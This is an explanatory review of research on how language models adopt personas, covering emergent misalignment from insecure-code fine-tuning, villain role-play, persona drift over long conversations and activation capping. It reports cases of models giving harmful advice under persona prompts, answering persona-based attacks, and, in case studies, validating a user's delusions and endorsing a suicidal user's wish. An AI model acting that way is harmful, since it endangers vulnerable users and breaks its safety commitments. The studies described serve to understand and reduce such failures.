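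When asked who it was, GPT-4.1 gave much the same reply whether the persona came from examples, fine-tuning or the full system prompt. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, it refused when given only the biographical examples but gave advice under the full system prompt. The last two rows of the table suggest that the exact instruction matters a lot. The name alone led to deep adoption of the role, while the request to answer in character more than tripled the value drift.

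The system prompt produced a deeper role than fine-tuning, which is surprising because Maiya and colleagues found that prompted characters broke easily. A reader of the post raised this objection and asked whether larger models might be better at following system prompts. That could explain some of the difference, since Maiya and colleagues' models were much smaller than the Llama model in the newer study.

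Deep adoption was often harmless. Marie Curie, the study's benign control, reached a high adoption depth with almost no value drift. So did Spiral, a persona that a short seed prompt brings out in GPT-4o. Its depth was 0.81, but the model still refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 out of 100 on a set of alignment questions. Curie's low drift is less informative because the value drift score doesn't count harmless changes. If playing Curie made a model give much less weight to authority, its susceptibility would rise but its value drift would not.

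A menacing name can also have little effect. The Thor persona appeared on its own in models that became misaligned during a UK AI Security Institute study. When Berczi and colleagues brought it out again, the model called itself Thor in all eight attempts but still refused all 40 harmful requests. The adoption depth was only 0.51, though, because the model soon went back to sounding like an assistant. Spiral is therefore a better example of a model adopting a role deeply and still behaving safely.

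Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar gap between a character's identity and its outlook. When Llama 3.3 70B was given a historical character through a system prompt alone, it always claimed to be that person, but its answers to open questions scored 59 out of 100 for how well they fitted the character. After fine-tuning, the score was 87.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was much harder to turn into Voldemort. With the full system prompt, its adoption depth was 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama. It rarely refused to answer the questions about its identity, but it often still presented itself as an assistant. Berczi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's character training suppresses new personas. But its susceptibility in the moral questionnaire was typical, so it does change its judgments when it plays ordinary people. Its resistance may be specific to villains, or to claiming another identity. The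 adoption score also falls when a model honestly says it is an AI.

Most of these scores come from only eight samples per question, and the wording of the questions can change them greatly. In one test of a fine-tuned model playing Voldemort, 80% of responses to a leading question gave the answer the researchers were looking for, but no responses to an open question did. The main scores come from the open versions.

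### Persona-model collapse

In Berczi and colleagues' tests, no model's values drifted far unless it had deeply adopted the persona. Emergent misalignment can cause large drift without that adoption, because a model fine-tuned on insecure code may give malicious answers while still presenting itself as an AI assistant. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) investigated whether this fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play characters.

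They call such damage persona-model collapse. The persona selection model offers a different explanation, in which harmful training gives more weight to malicious characters but leaves the language model's ability to simulate characters intact. If that ability deteriorates, a model should have trouble keeping each character consistent and telling characters apart.

Costa and Vicente fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on the insecure code Betley and colleagues had used. As a control, they trained other copies on matching examples of secure code. All the models then answered the moral questionnaire while playing the same 100 personas as before.

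Robustness fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. The table shows results for three of the models.

| Model | Robustness: original, secure, insecure | Susceptibility: original, secure, insecure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.48, 6.70, 4.88 | 0.82, 0.66, 1.13 |
| GPT-4o | 9.75, 5.56, 3.05 | 0.79, 0.72, 1.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.75, 4.68, 2.46 | 0.90, 0.91, 1.44 |

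A low robustness score isn't in itself a sign of misalignment. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o was about as robust as Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3 were without it. By contrast, insecure code raised susceptibility in all three fine-tuned models above the highest value among the 15 models in the earlier study, while secure code left it about the same or lower. So later training can change susceptibility, even if pre-training normally determines it.

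Higher susceptibility means that the characters differ more overall, but the model may still be drawing cruder distinctions between them. Ratings at the extremes of the scale made up 19% of GPT-4o's answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. In the invented example, suppose that the veteran and the teacher always answered 5 and the DJ always answered 0. Susceptibility would rise from 1.22 to 2.36, but the veteran and the teacher would now be indistinguishable.

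The researchers left a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, out of their main analysis because harmless training on secure code had affected it almost as much as harmful training on insecure code. Its robustness fell by about 35% after either kind of training, and the insecure version gave a rating of 5 in 75% of its answers. Excluding it makes the average difference between secure and insecure code slightly larger.

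### A new villain or a damaged ability

Costa and Vicente tested whether training on insecure code had simply turned the assistant into a villain. They asked the original models to play eight cruel characters, including a gang enforcer and a vengeful prison guard, and compared their answers with those the fine-tuned models gave without a role. The table shows GPT-4o's average ratings.

| GPT-4o | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
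|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.42 | 4.28 | 2.38 | 2.35 | 1.83 |
| Original, playing cruel characters | 0.95 | 1.00 | 3.77 | 4.22 | 3.17 |
| After secure code | 4.68 | 4.85 | 2.55 | 2.43 | 1.33 |
| After insecure code | 4.20 | 5.00 | 4.67 | 5.00 | 4.52 |

The cruel characters gave low ratings to harm and fairness, whereas the model trained on insecure code gave high ratings to everything. Costa and Vicente take this as evidence that the default persona has lost some of its moral distinctions. The difference is also evidence that the model had not become one of these eight characters. But all eight are openly cruel, and someone who hides flaws in a stranger's code is more likely to be a deceiver, who might well claim to care about every moral principle.

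The insecure version of GPT-4o may also have become worse at answering questionnaires, which could explain some of its odd ratings. When asked for a single digit, it failed to give one in about a third of its attempts, while the original and secure versions almost never failed.

Looking inside a model can help to separate these explanations. If the ability to simulate characters has deteriorated, different persona prompts should produce more similar activations. The participation ratio is one way to measure this. It estimates how many directions the differences between personas effectively occupy, using the variance λ along each principal component:

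participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

If three components each have a variance of 4, the ratio is 12² / 48 = 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the total is the same, but the ratio is 12² / 102 ≈ 1.4, because most of the variance lies along one direction. A fall in the ratio would mean that the personas differed along fewer directions than before.

Costa and Vicente analysed activations in only one model family, with a single training run for each condition. Resampling the personas let them estimate how much the result depended on which personas they chose, but not how much it would vary between training runs. The activation analysis therefore can't show whether training on insecure code causes a collapse in general.

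Evidence from other models counts against a literal collapse of the persona space. In a small exploratory project on fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the participation ratio, which a collapse would lower, rose in every case, including in the models that hadn't become misaligned. Most of the change was a shift common to all the personas. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, also found that the arrangement of personality traits stayed highly stable after harmful fine-tuning. They could use directions from the original model to control misalignment in the fine-tuned one. Removing such directions raised the rate of misaligned answers above 40%, and strengthening them reduced it below 3%.

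Other representations do change. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the direction separating true from false statements in Llama 3.3 70B before and after training that caused emergent misalignment, and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.58. Overall, a fine-tuned model probably still represents many distinct characters but answers as them less reliably than before.

### What the secure-code control implies

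The secure-code results matter more to ordinary developers than the insecure-code results. A company is unlikely to train its tutor to write insecure code, but it might well fine-tune the tutor on thousands of correct solutions to programming exercises. In these experiments, similar training made every model's roles less consistent.

The averages of 60% and 75% make the harmless training look almost as disruptive as the harmful training, partly because robustness is the reciprocal of variation. GPT-4o's answers within a persona varied by 0.10 rating points before fine-tuning, 0.18 after secure code and 0.33 after insecure code, so the increase after harmless training was about a third of the increase after harmful training. The proportion was just under half for Qwen3-235B and about three fifths for GPT-4.1. These variations are small on a scale from 0 to 5, and users might not notice them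 in a conversation.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on secure code also made the 100 personas' answers much more similar on questions about harming people or treating them unfairly. The model's susceptibility fell from 0.60 to 0.16 on care and from 0.61 to 0.14 on fairness. One reason may be that its answers had moved towards the top of the scale, since without a role it now rated these two subjects 4.88 and 5.00. On loyalty, authority and purity, the personas still differed from one another, but each persona's answers became less consistent.

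This is evidence that narrow training can make roles harder to play without making them riskier, since training on secure code caused little or no misalignment in Betley and colleagues' experiments. It also seems possible for a role to be risky without being hard to play, since the model took on the Voldemort role deeply under a full system prompt and its values drifted a lot.

The results are less informative about training on one default persona, because secure-code data is narrow in subject and format as well as voice, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Claude's developer trained one character across a very wide range of subjects, and Claude was highly robust, which is a reason to doubt that a single voice causes the problem.

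Questionnaire ratings may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves when someone asks it for help. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared questionnaire results with a separate measure of the same values in four pairs of base and post-trained models. The two measures agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.32 for the base models and 0.34 for the post-trained ones. Costa and Vicente reduce this problem by comparing versions of the same model, but the standard personality questionnaire they also used still relies on ratings. A tutoring company that fine-tunes its model on programming exercises would learn more by having the pirate teach several lessons again and checking whether it still gives consistent advice when a pupil asks about cheating.

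## Whether training on one default makes other roles harder to play

A questionnaire can show whether a character's opinions stay the same, but not whether the model plays the character well. To measure acting, researchers give a model a scene to perform and have a judge look for lines that don't fit the character. Models do noticeably worse when the character is selfish or cruel.

### Playing heroes and villains

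Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had 18 versions of leading chat models perform scenes from novels. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the characters into four moral levels and built a test set of 800, with 200 at each level. The models received a profile of the character, a description of the scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A judge model then listed every inconsistency and gave it between 1 and 5 deduction points. The score for each performance was:

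score = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × D_max + 0.15 × T

D is the total of the deductions, D_max is the largest one, and T is the number of times the character speaks, which offsets the extra chances for mistakes in a longer performance. Suppose a model plays a ruthless pirate captain who speaks four times. If it gets a 3-point deduction for apologizing to a prisoner and a 1-point deduction for using a modern phrase, its score is 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3.

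| Moral level | Typical character | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | Selfless and heroic, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or questionable methods | 3.14 |
| Egoists | Self-serving, but not necessarily malicious | 2.71 |
| Villains | Set on harming others, such as Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

Most of the decline occurs between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. Villains score only another 0.09 lower than egoists, so models seem to have trouble portraying selfishness even when the character doesn't want to hurt anyone. Letting models reason before answering didn't help.

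Among the villains, hypocritical, deceitful and selfish characters lost the most points. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to charm her way into a rival king's tower. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of smiles and veiled provocations, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with open insults and physical threats. Yi and colleagues attribute such failures to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful and so makes it harder for them to portray deceit convincingly.

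The trait scores only partly fit this explanation. Loyal characters lost more points than cruel ones at both levels where the two traits appeared, even though safety training doesn't discourage loyalty. Some traits may simply be hard to write.

General ability doesn't explain the ranking either. GLM-4.6 was the best villain but ranked only tenth on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning was in Arena's top group but ranked fourteenth as a villain. Across all 18 entries, the rank correlation between the published Arena and villain scores is about −0.02, which is almost no relationship. But all the entries were strong models with similar Arena scores, so the comparison can't show whether a much weaker model would play villains just as well.

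Yi and colleagues also argue that performance drops more for strongly safety-trained models, such as Claude, when they play villains. With reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.75 points lower on villains than on paragons. But the drop was nearly as large for Grok 4 Fast (0.72) and Qwen3-Max (0.71), so it is not specific to Claude.

### Which stage of training weakens the villains

The villain study tested only finished models, so it couldn't show when in training the difficulty began. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a version from each stage of post-training. The table shows how faithfully each version played moral and immoral characters. Its scores use a different scale from those above.

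| Latest stage of training | Moral characters | Immoral characters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 15.88 | 13.44 |
| Learning from preferred and rejected answers | 16.67 | 7.01 |
| Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 15.24 | 7.58 |

Preference training nearly halved the model's fidelity to immoral characters and left its fidelity to moral ones about the same. Before that stage, the gap between the two was small and not statistically significant. This is much stronger evidence for Yi and colleagues' explanation than a comparison of finished models, although it comes from a single model family.

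Jun and colleagues also tested whether the characters' morality caused the lower role-play scores. Scores differed little between famous and newly invented characters. When they changed only a moral character's goals to immoral ones, DeepSeek-V3.2's overall role-play score fell from 44.82 to 30.12. They caution that immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder to portray regardless of how the model was trained.

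Preference training seems to have suppressed the villains without erasing them. Jun and colleagues brought them back by changing how a model chooses each word. They compared its predictions under the full character profile with its predictions under a copy that left out the immoral parts, then exaggerated the difference:

adjusted prediction = full + α × (full − cleaned)

With α set to 1, Qwen3-8B's fidelity to immoral characters rose from 6.39 to 14.38, about the same as its fidelity to moral ones. Qwen3-8B had no further training, so it must already have been able to play these characters, as the persona selection model predicts.

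Post-training gives a model its default persona, but as a whole it also makes the model better at playing other roles when asked. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) scored how well each sentence of a model's writing fitted an assigned persona. The base model Llama-3-8B scored 0.41 out of 1, and its post-trained version scored 0.65. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) likewise attributes a model's ability to follow a persona prompt to the training stage that teaches it to follow instructions.

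### A harmless role that assistants play badly

Playing an ordinary chatbot user is a better test than playing a villain of whether a default persona makes roles harder in general, because no safety rule prevents a model from being a vague or impatient user. Researchers often have one model play the user to test another.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that models trained as assistants are too cooperative and orderly when they play the user, whereas real users are often inconsistent. UserLM-8b, a model trained to write the user's side, kept to the role better. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes several other studies in which simulated users wrote long, polite messages full of explanation.

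This is good evidence that assistant training can make a harmless role harder to play. Pupils simulated by an assistant-trained model may be unusually patient and clear about what they don't understand, so a company that tests its maths tutor on them may overestimate how well the tutor explains fractions.

### Is the loss a fault or intended?

Whether a developer should fix these failures depends on whom the character's behaviour affects. In the tower scene, the queen deceives only another fictional character, so replacing her manipulation with shouting makes the scene worse without making anyone safer. But if a tutor playing a pirate deceives the pupil, it has broken a core commitment, and a model that resists doing so is working as intended.

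Jun and colleagues' results suggest that much of the lost villainous role-play is harmless. When they restored it, the share of immoral characters' lines flagged by a safety classifier rose from 0.30% to 0.69% in Qwen3-8B and from 0.22% to 0.50% in a Mistral model. The classifier judged one line at a time, so it could have missed manipulation that builds up over a long conversation.

There is less reason to call a departure from the role a fault when a model has to choose what to do. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song et al., 2026) contains nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a role's values conflict with ordinary ethics. For example, a trade compliance officer has to decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. Of the 17 models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the role's values least often, in 13% of its choices, and GPT-4.1 did so most often, in 59%. Twelve of the models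 favoured the role's values in less than half of their choices.

Lai and colleagues call this a failure of role-play, but many users would want these choices. An AI agent working as a compliance officer should report the problem. GPT-4o also wrote each role's values to oppose the ethical ones, so a model that reports the problem may be portraying a compliance officer well.

Fine-tuning can change this tendency. After training on similar dilemmas, two small models favoured the role more often in all eight categories of role, and their general role-play scores changed little. The training also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of truthfulness by about 3 percentage points. Developers therefore have to decide which roles should be allowed to change a model's choices, and they can't decide that from a single score for role fidelity.

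### Rewarding correct answers under many personas

Villains and dilemmas involve values, but most role prompts don't. If a tutor plays a pirate in a fractions lesson, the company mainly needs correct answers and a recognizable pirate. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studies both the correctness of answers and how recognizable the persona is, and compares training without personas to training with many.

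The training used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a maths problem, and a program checks each final answer against the known one. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Training makes solutions like the successful ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The program doesn't check tone, so a correct answer earns the same reward in a pirate's voice as in textbook prose.

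To measure how much a persona affects accuracy, Oh and colleagues introduced the persona stability score:

persona stability score = lowest accuracy under any persona / highest accuracy under any persona

A model that solves 30% of problems as a carpenter and 60% as a physics professor would score 0.5. A score of 1 means the persona doesn't affect accuracy.

The score doesn't measure how well a model plays a role, since a model that ignored every role prompt would score 1. Playing a role well can even lower the score. In one example, the researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to be a kindergartener who had just learned numbers, then asked for the distance between two points on a graph. It replied that its teacher had only taught it the numbers 1 to 10, which suits the character but counts as a wrong answer.

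Oh and colleagues first surveyed published models. On MATH500, a set of 500 difficult maths problems, the Qwen3 family had the highest stability scores and the Llama family generally had the lowest. Qwen's training included verifiable rewards and Llama's did not, which the researchers take as a sign that these rewards make models more stable. They also found that more stable models may be worse at acting. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B each played a kindergartener, a judge model chose Llama's version in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen's in 33.0%.

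These comparisons are weak evidence about the rewards, because the families differ in many other ways. Only the largest of the Qwen3 models in the survey went through this training directly, and the smaller ones were trained to imitate larger Qwen models. Qwen3-32B also solved more than 80% of the MATH500 problems under every persona, so its stability score could hardly have been low. On AIME 2024, a harder set of competition problems, Llama 3.3 70B was slightly more stable than Qwen3-32B (0.71 versus 0.67).

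### How a reward for answers selects a style

Although the reward ignores style, Oh and colleagues argue that training with it still changes which styles a model uses. Some styles lead to correct answers more often, so they collect more reward. In their simplified account, the new share of each style is proportional to:

old share × [1 + (k − 1) × accuracy of the style]

Here k = e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weaker penalty gives a larger k and allows a bigger change.

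Suppose a model answers half the time in textbook prose, with 80% accuracy, and half the time as a chatty storyteller, with 20% accuracy. If k is 10, the textbook style's weight is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 and the storyteller's by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The textbook style's share rises from 50% to about 75%, even though nobody asked for textbook prose. Training of this kind could make a model less likely to answer as a storyteller, simply because its answers in that style contained more mistakes.

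The same reasoning gives a formula for accuracy when the persona is part of the prompt during training. The training multiplies the probability of every correct solution by k, leaves the wrong ones alone, and then rescales the total to 1. If a persona's accuracy on a problem starts at μ, it becomes:

α(μ) = kμ / (kμ + 1 − μ)

With k = 10, a persona that starts at 0.2 reaches 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71, and one that starts at 0.8 reaches 8 / 8.2, or about 0.98.

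| Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training (k = 10) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 |

The weaker personas gain more because they have more room to improve. If the least accurate persona starts at 0.2 and the most accurate at 0.8, the stability score rises from 0.25 to about 0.73. A persona that never produces a correct answer stays at zero, because training has no correct answers to reinforce.

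The formula describes an ideal result, which real training only approaches. It also assumes the model was trained under the persona. Ordinary training has no role prompts, so the model trains in the styles of its default persona, and a later request to play a pirate may lead it to a style it rarely used in training. Oh and colleagues therefore add a randomly chosen persona to each training problem, a method they call PerMix-RLVR.

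The paper acknowledges that its theory doesn't extend to role-play. A maths problem has the same correct answer for every persona, but a good reply from a pirate would be a bad one from a lawyer. The theory predicts that mixed-persona training will make accuracy more even across personas, but it gives no reason to expect better role-play.

### One starting model, six versions

The controlled experiment avoids the problems of comparing model families. Oh and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained every version on the same school maths problems. The mixed versions used 25 personas, including a detective, a grandmother, a conspiracy theorist and Harry Potter. They then tested all the versions on 16 other personas.

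In the next table, role consistency is a 1-to-5 rating of how well a model keeps its assigned identity when questioned. The other columns show results on MATH500.

| Training | Role consistency | Accuracy, worst persona | Accuracy, best persona | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.19 | 28.6% | 46.0% | 0.619 |
| Fine-tuning, no personas | 2.53 | 30.3% | 37.2% | 0.805 |
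| Fine-tuning, mixed personas, ordinary answers | 2.88 | 33.0% | 35.3% | 0.880 |
| Fine-tuning, mixed personas, answers in character | 3.31 | 24.8% | 41.2% | 0.591 |
| Reinforcement learning, no personas | 3.06 | 34.0% | 49.6% | 0.675 |
| Reinforcement learning, mixed personas | 3.41 | 41.0% | 48.6% | 0.818 |

The stability scores differ slightly from the ratios of the accuracies shown, probably because the researchers averaged over five runs.

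Plain fine-tuning harmed role-play the most. The model learned to copy worked solutions in a dry, impersonal voice, and it used that voice even when asked to be a kindergartener. Its high stability score shouldn't count in its favor, because the model became more stable partly by doing worse under its best persona.

Varying the role prompts did not repair this when the answers stayed impersonal. Role consistency remained below its starting level, because training in effect taught the model to ignore the prompt. It rose above that level only when the answers varied too, with GPT-5 mini rewriting them in each persona's voice, but math accuracy under the worst persona then fell to 24.8%.

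Mixed-persona reinforcement learning improved both. A likely reason is that the model learned from its own attempts, which were already partly in character, and the penalty kept it close to its original way of playing the role. In one example, the model, playing a kindergartener, correctly answers the square root of 117 and explains, still in a child's voice, that a friend who is good at maths helped to simplify it.

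Training without personas doesn't always make roles much harder to play. Reinforcement learning without personas lowered role consistency only slightly, and OLMo's fidelity to characters also changed little in the stage that used verifiable rewards. Training did much more damage when it made the model imitate answers in one voice or favoured the answers that people preferred.

The small differences in role consistency may be noise. The researchers give no error bars, and every published score is consistent with an average of 32 ratings, possibly from two judge models each rating 16 personas once. In that case, plain reinforcement learning lost only 4 points in total across the 32 ratings. Plain fine-tuning lost 21, so its drop is more convincing. Mixed-persona reinforcement learning finished 11 points ahead of plain reinforcement learning.

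Mixing personas also failed to help in some other experiments. Oh and colleagues trained further copies to imitate answers from larger models, with and without personas. Role consistency rose from 2.72 to 3.09 when the answers came from a Llama model, but fell slightly when they came from a Qwen or Gemma model. The benefit seems to depend on the training method and the source of the answers.

### Does the stability carry over to other tasks?

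The next table compares stability scores on the maths problems used for training, on harder maths and on programming.

| Test | Starting model | Reinforcement learning, no personas | Reinforcement learning, mixed personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.975 |
| MATH500 | 0.619 | 0.675 | 0.818 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.286 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| Easy programming problems | 0.741 | 0.721 | 0.767 |
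| Medium programming problems | 0.167 | 0.400 | 0.355 |

The mixed version was clearly more stable on MATH500 but only slightly more stable on easy programming problems, and the plain version did better on medium ones. The models solved only about 2% of the medium problems, so a few lucky answers could change the stability score considerably. The score is also zero if any one persona solves nothing, however well the others do.

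Even the MATH500 scores depend on the test setup. The same starting model scored 0.715 in the survey of published models and 0.619 in the controlled experiment. That difference is larger than the gain from plain reinforcement learning, but about half the gain from the mixed version.

Mixing personas may also limit improvement on difficult problems. On AIME 2024, average accuracy rose from 2.7% to 5.8% with plain reinforcement learning, but only to 3.8% with mixed personas. A company whose tutor teaches advanced maths might reasonably prefer the plain version, even if it plays other roles less convincingly.

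This experiment is the closest available to a direct test of one default persona against many, because the starting model and the training problems were the same. But the starting model had already been through post-training and had its own default persona. The experiment therefore shows the effect of further training in one voice or in many, but not how a model would turn out if it had learned many personas from the beginning. The training problems were also all about maths, so the plain versions were narrow in subject as well as in character.

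The experiment provides little evidence on whether roles become riskier. Its only safety-related measure rates how well a model avoids toxic replies when someone provokes its character. This rating rose from 2.91 to 3.25 with plain reinforcement learning and to 3.03 with mixed personas, a difference that could easily be noise. The researchers did not reward the model for keeping its refusals, and they did not measure refusal rates, which fell sharply when Zhao, Hu and colleagues trained models on single characters. Other researchers have designed mixed-role training specifically for safety.

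## Persona drift over long conversations

Most of the training experiments tested a role in a single answer or a short exchange. Real conversations can go on for hours, and a model's persona can change during them without further training or a request to change it. A model with no assigned role may drift away from its default persona, while a model told to play a character may drift back towards the default.

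### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues studied drift away from the default persona by having one model play the user while another replied. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI. For each subject, the researchers invented five users with short backstories and had the model Kimi K2 generate 20 topics for each user, which gave 100 conversations per subject of up to 15 turns each. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the users in separate runs, so that the results would not depend on a single simulator. Gemma, Qwen and Llama replied without a system prompt, and the researchers tracked their position on the Assistant Axis.

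The models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within their normal range. They moved much further from their default persona in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. All three models showed this pattern, whichever simulator played the user.

Lu and colleagues then grouped the users' messages by meaning to see which kinds came before the lowest readings. Requests for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation kept the models near the default. The models moved away from it when users demanded that they stop hedging or describe what their existence feels like, disclosed something painful about themselves, or asked for creative writing in a particular voice. A low reading is not always a fault, since a model may be writing in a rougher, more ironic voice because a user asked for it.

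A simulated user may not behave like a real one, and results can depend heavily on which model plays the user. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), three models played companion characters while another model, playing the user, pressured them over many turns. The pressure led to unsafe behaviour in 18.65% of dialogues when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, but in 5.13% when GPT-4o mini did. Lu and colleagues' results agreed across three simulators, so the direction of the drift they found is fairly trustworthy, but how far a model would drift with real people is less certain.

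### Does drift accumulate?

To test whether models drift a little further with each answer, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into lists of numbers representing their meaning. They then used a regression to predict, from each message, the model's position on the axis in its next answer and how much that position had changed since its previous answer. The messages predicted the position well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but barely predicted the change (R² of 0.10).

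The table uses an invented conversation with the tutor to show why the difference matters. In the middle column, only the pupil's latest message affects the tutor's position. In the last column, each message about panic moves the tutor one unit further from the default, and homework questions don't move it. The change from the previous turn is in brackets.

| Pupil's message | Position if only the latest message matters | Position if the effects add up |
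|---|---|---|
| Homework | 4 | 4 |
| Exam panic | 1 (−3) | 3 (−1) |
| Exam panic | 1 (0) | 2 (−1) |
| Homework | 4 (+3) | 2 (0) |

If only the latest message matters, a message about panic always puts the tutor at 1, whether that is a change of −3 or 0. If the effects add up, the same message always moves the tutor by −1, but the tutor can end up at 3 or 2. Lu and colleagues' results look much more like the first case. The model's position seems to depend mainly on what the user has just said, and less on its previous position.

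If so, the drift accumulates mostly in the conversation itself. A warm reply encourages the user to write a more personal message, which draws a warmer reply, and the readings fall turn by turn even if the model responds afresh each time. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each message depends on the conversation before it.

The regression doesn't rule out some build-up inside the model. Some of its success probably comes from distinguishing subjects, since messages about a bug and messages about grief are easy to separate and tend to come with different positions. One case study also suggests some inertia. When a user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, its position dropped at once, but ordinary requests for explanations took several turns to move it back. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but once it returned to its normal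 range, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts.

Fifteen turns is also short compared with programmers' sessions with AI agents. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on three real work sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each session ran to thousands of turns. At various points, they copied the conversation, asked an unrelated question in the copy, such as what the model's favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored the answers from 0, for a personal claim with no hedging, to 3, for a typical assistant reply.

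After a coding session of 9,643 turns, answers scored 0.72 points lower on average than after filler. The model said it had no favourite language after the filler but chose Python after the coding session. Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps models near the default, but the two studies measured different things. A model can stay close to the default while it fixes a bug and still answer a personal question less guardedly afterwards. Across six of the models that drifted, the gap was 0.63 for questions such as "Are we friends?" and only 0.09 for questions such as "What is your name?" Stating a preference for Python is also far from harmful, although the same drift made some replies longer and caused models to ignore formatting instructions.

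The gap was present at all 12 points in the session, including the start, so slow accumulation can't explain all of it. Replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary, as coding agents do when they run out of space, did not reliably close the gap. A single reminder message closed it in every model Ding and colleagues tried it on. This fits the regression, because it shows that one recent message can strongly affect the persona even after a very long session.

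### Distance from the default and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model becomes more dangerous as it moves away from its default persona. They combined their 275 role prompts with ten unrelated questions, producing 2,750 opening exchanges that put the model at many different positions along the axis. They followed each exchange with 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the opening answer was from the default, the more often the answer to the harmful question was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

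A correlation of that size means that position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The character also matters, which is why Qwen was more harmful as a demon than as an angel equally far from the default. Models that stayed near the default very rarely gave harmful answers, so closeness to it was a good sign of safety, but distance from it showed only that harm was possible.

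The models in this experiment left the default persona in response to a role prompt, not through natural drift. The same prompt could have caused both the low reading and the harmful answer, so the correlation can't show whether a tutor that has spent two hours comforting a lonely pupil would also become more willing to explain ransomware.

The evidence that natural drift does harm comes from case studies. In one, a user kept telling Qwen that it was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen hedged at first and later assured the user, "You're not losing touch with reality", and praised them as a pioneer. In another, Qwen promised to be a user's constant companion as they withdrew from everyone else, and missed a possible allusion to suicide. Llama went further, endorsing a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. In each conversation, the model's position on the axis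 fell as its replies got worse.

The researchers designed these conversations to mimic users who might provoke worrying replies, so the cases don't show how often such replies occur. Refusal rates would miss this kind of harm, because none of these users asked for anything that would count as dangerous in a standard safety test. Part of the problem was the model agreeing with whatever the user believed, which is a risk even without drift.

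### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent these failures with activation capping, which sets a limit on how far a model can move from its default. Ordinary steering pushes the activations by the same amount all the time. Capping leaves them alone until the model's position falls below a floor, and then raises it to the floor:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of one, h·v is the model's position along it, and τ is the floor. In the earlier invented example, the pirate had the activation (0, 5) and a position of −3, so a floor of 3 moves it up by 6 units:

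(0, 5) + 6 × (0.8, −0.6) = (4.8, 1.4)

The tutor's value of 3.4 is already above the floor, so it stays the same. The pirate also keeps whatever distinguishes it in directions perpendicular to the axis.

Capping a single layer had little effect, so the researchers capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle or later part of the model. They set the minimum at about the level of a typical default answer. Capping these layers reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on the persona-based attacks used in the steering experiments. That is a large improvement, but a model that gave harmful answers to 80% of the attacks would still do so about 32% of the time.

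To check for side effects, Lu and colleagues tested the capped models on instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and understanding emotions. Overall, the models did about as well as they had without capping, and slightly better on some tests. The researchers had tried many combinations of layers and floors and chose one that did well on these measures, so the results may be somewhat better than a developer would get on new tests.

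Capping also improved the replies in the case studies. When the researchers replayed the conversations with the same user messages, Qwen stopped encouraging the user's theories about its consciousness, and both models suggested contact with other people. Llama treated the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. Because the user messages were fixed, the test doesn't show how the conversations would have continued if the users had responded to the new replies.

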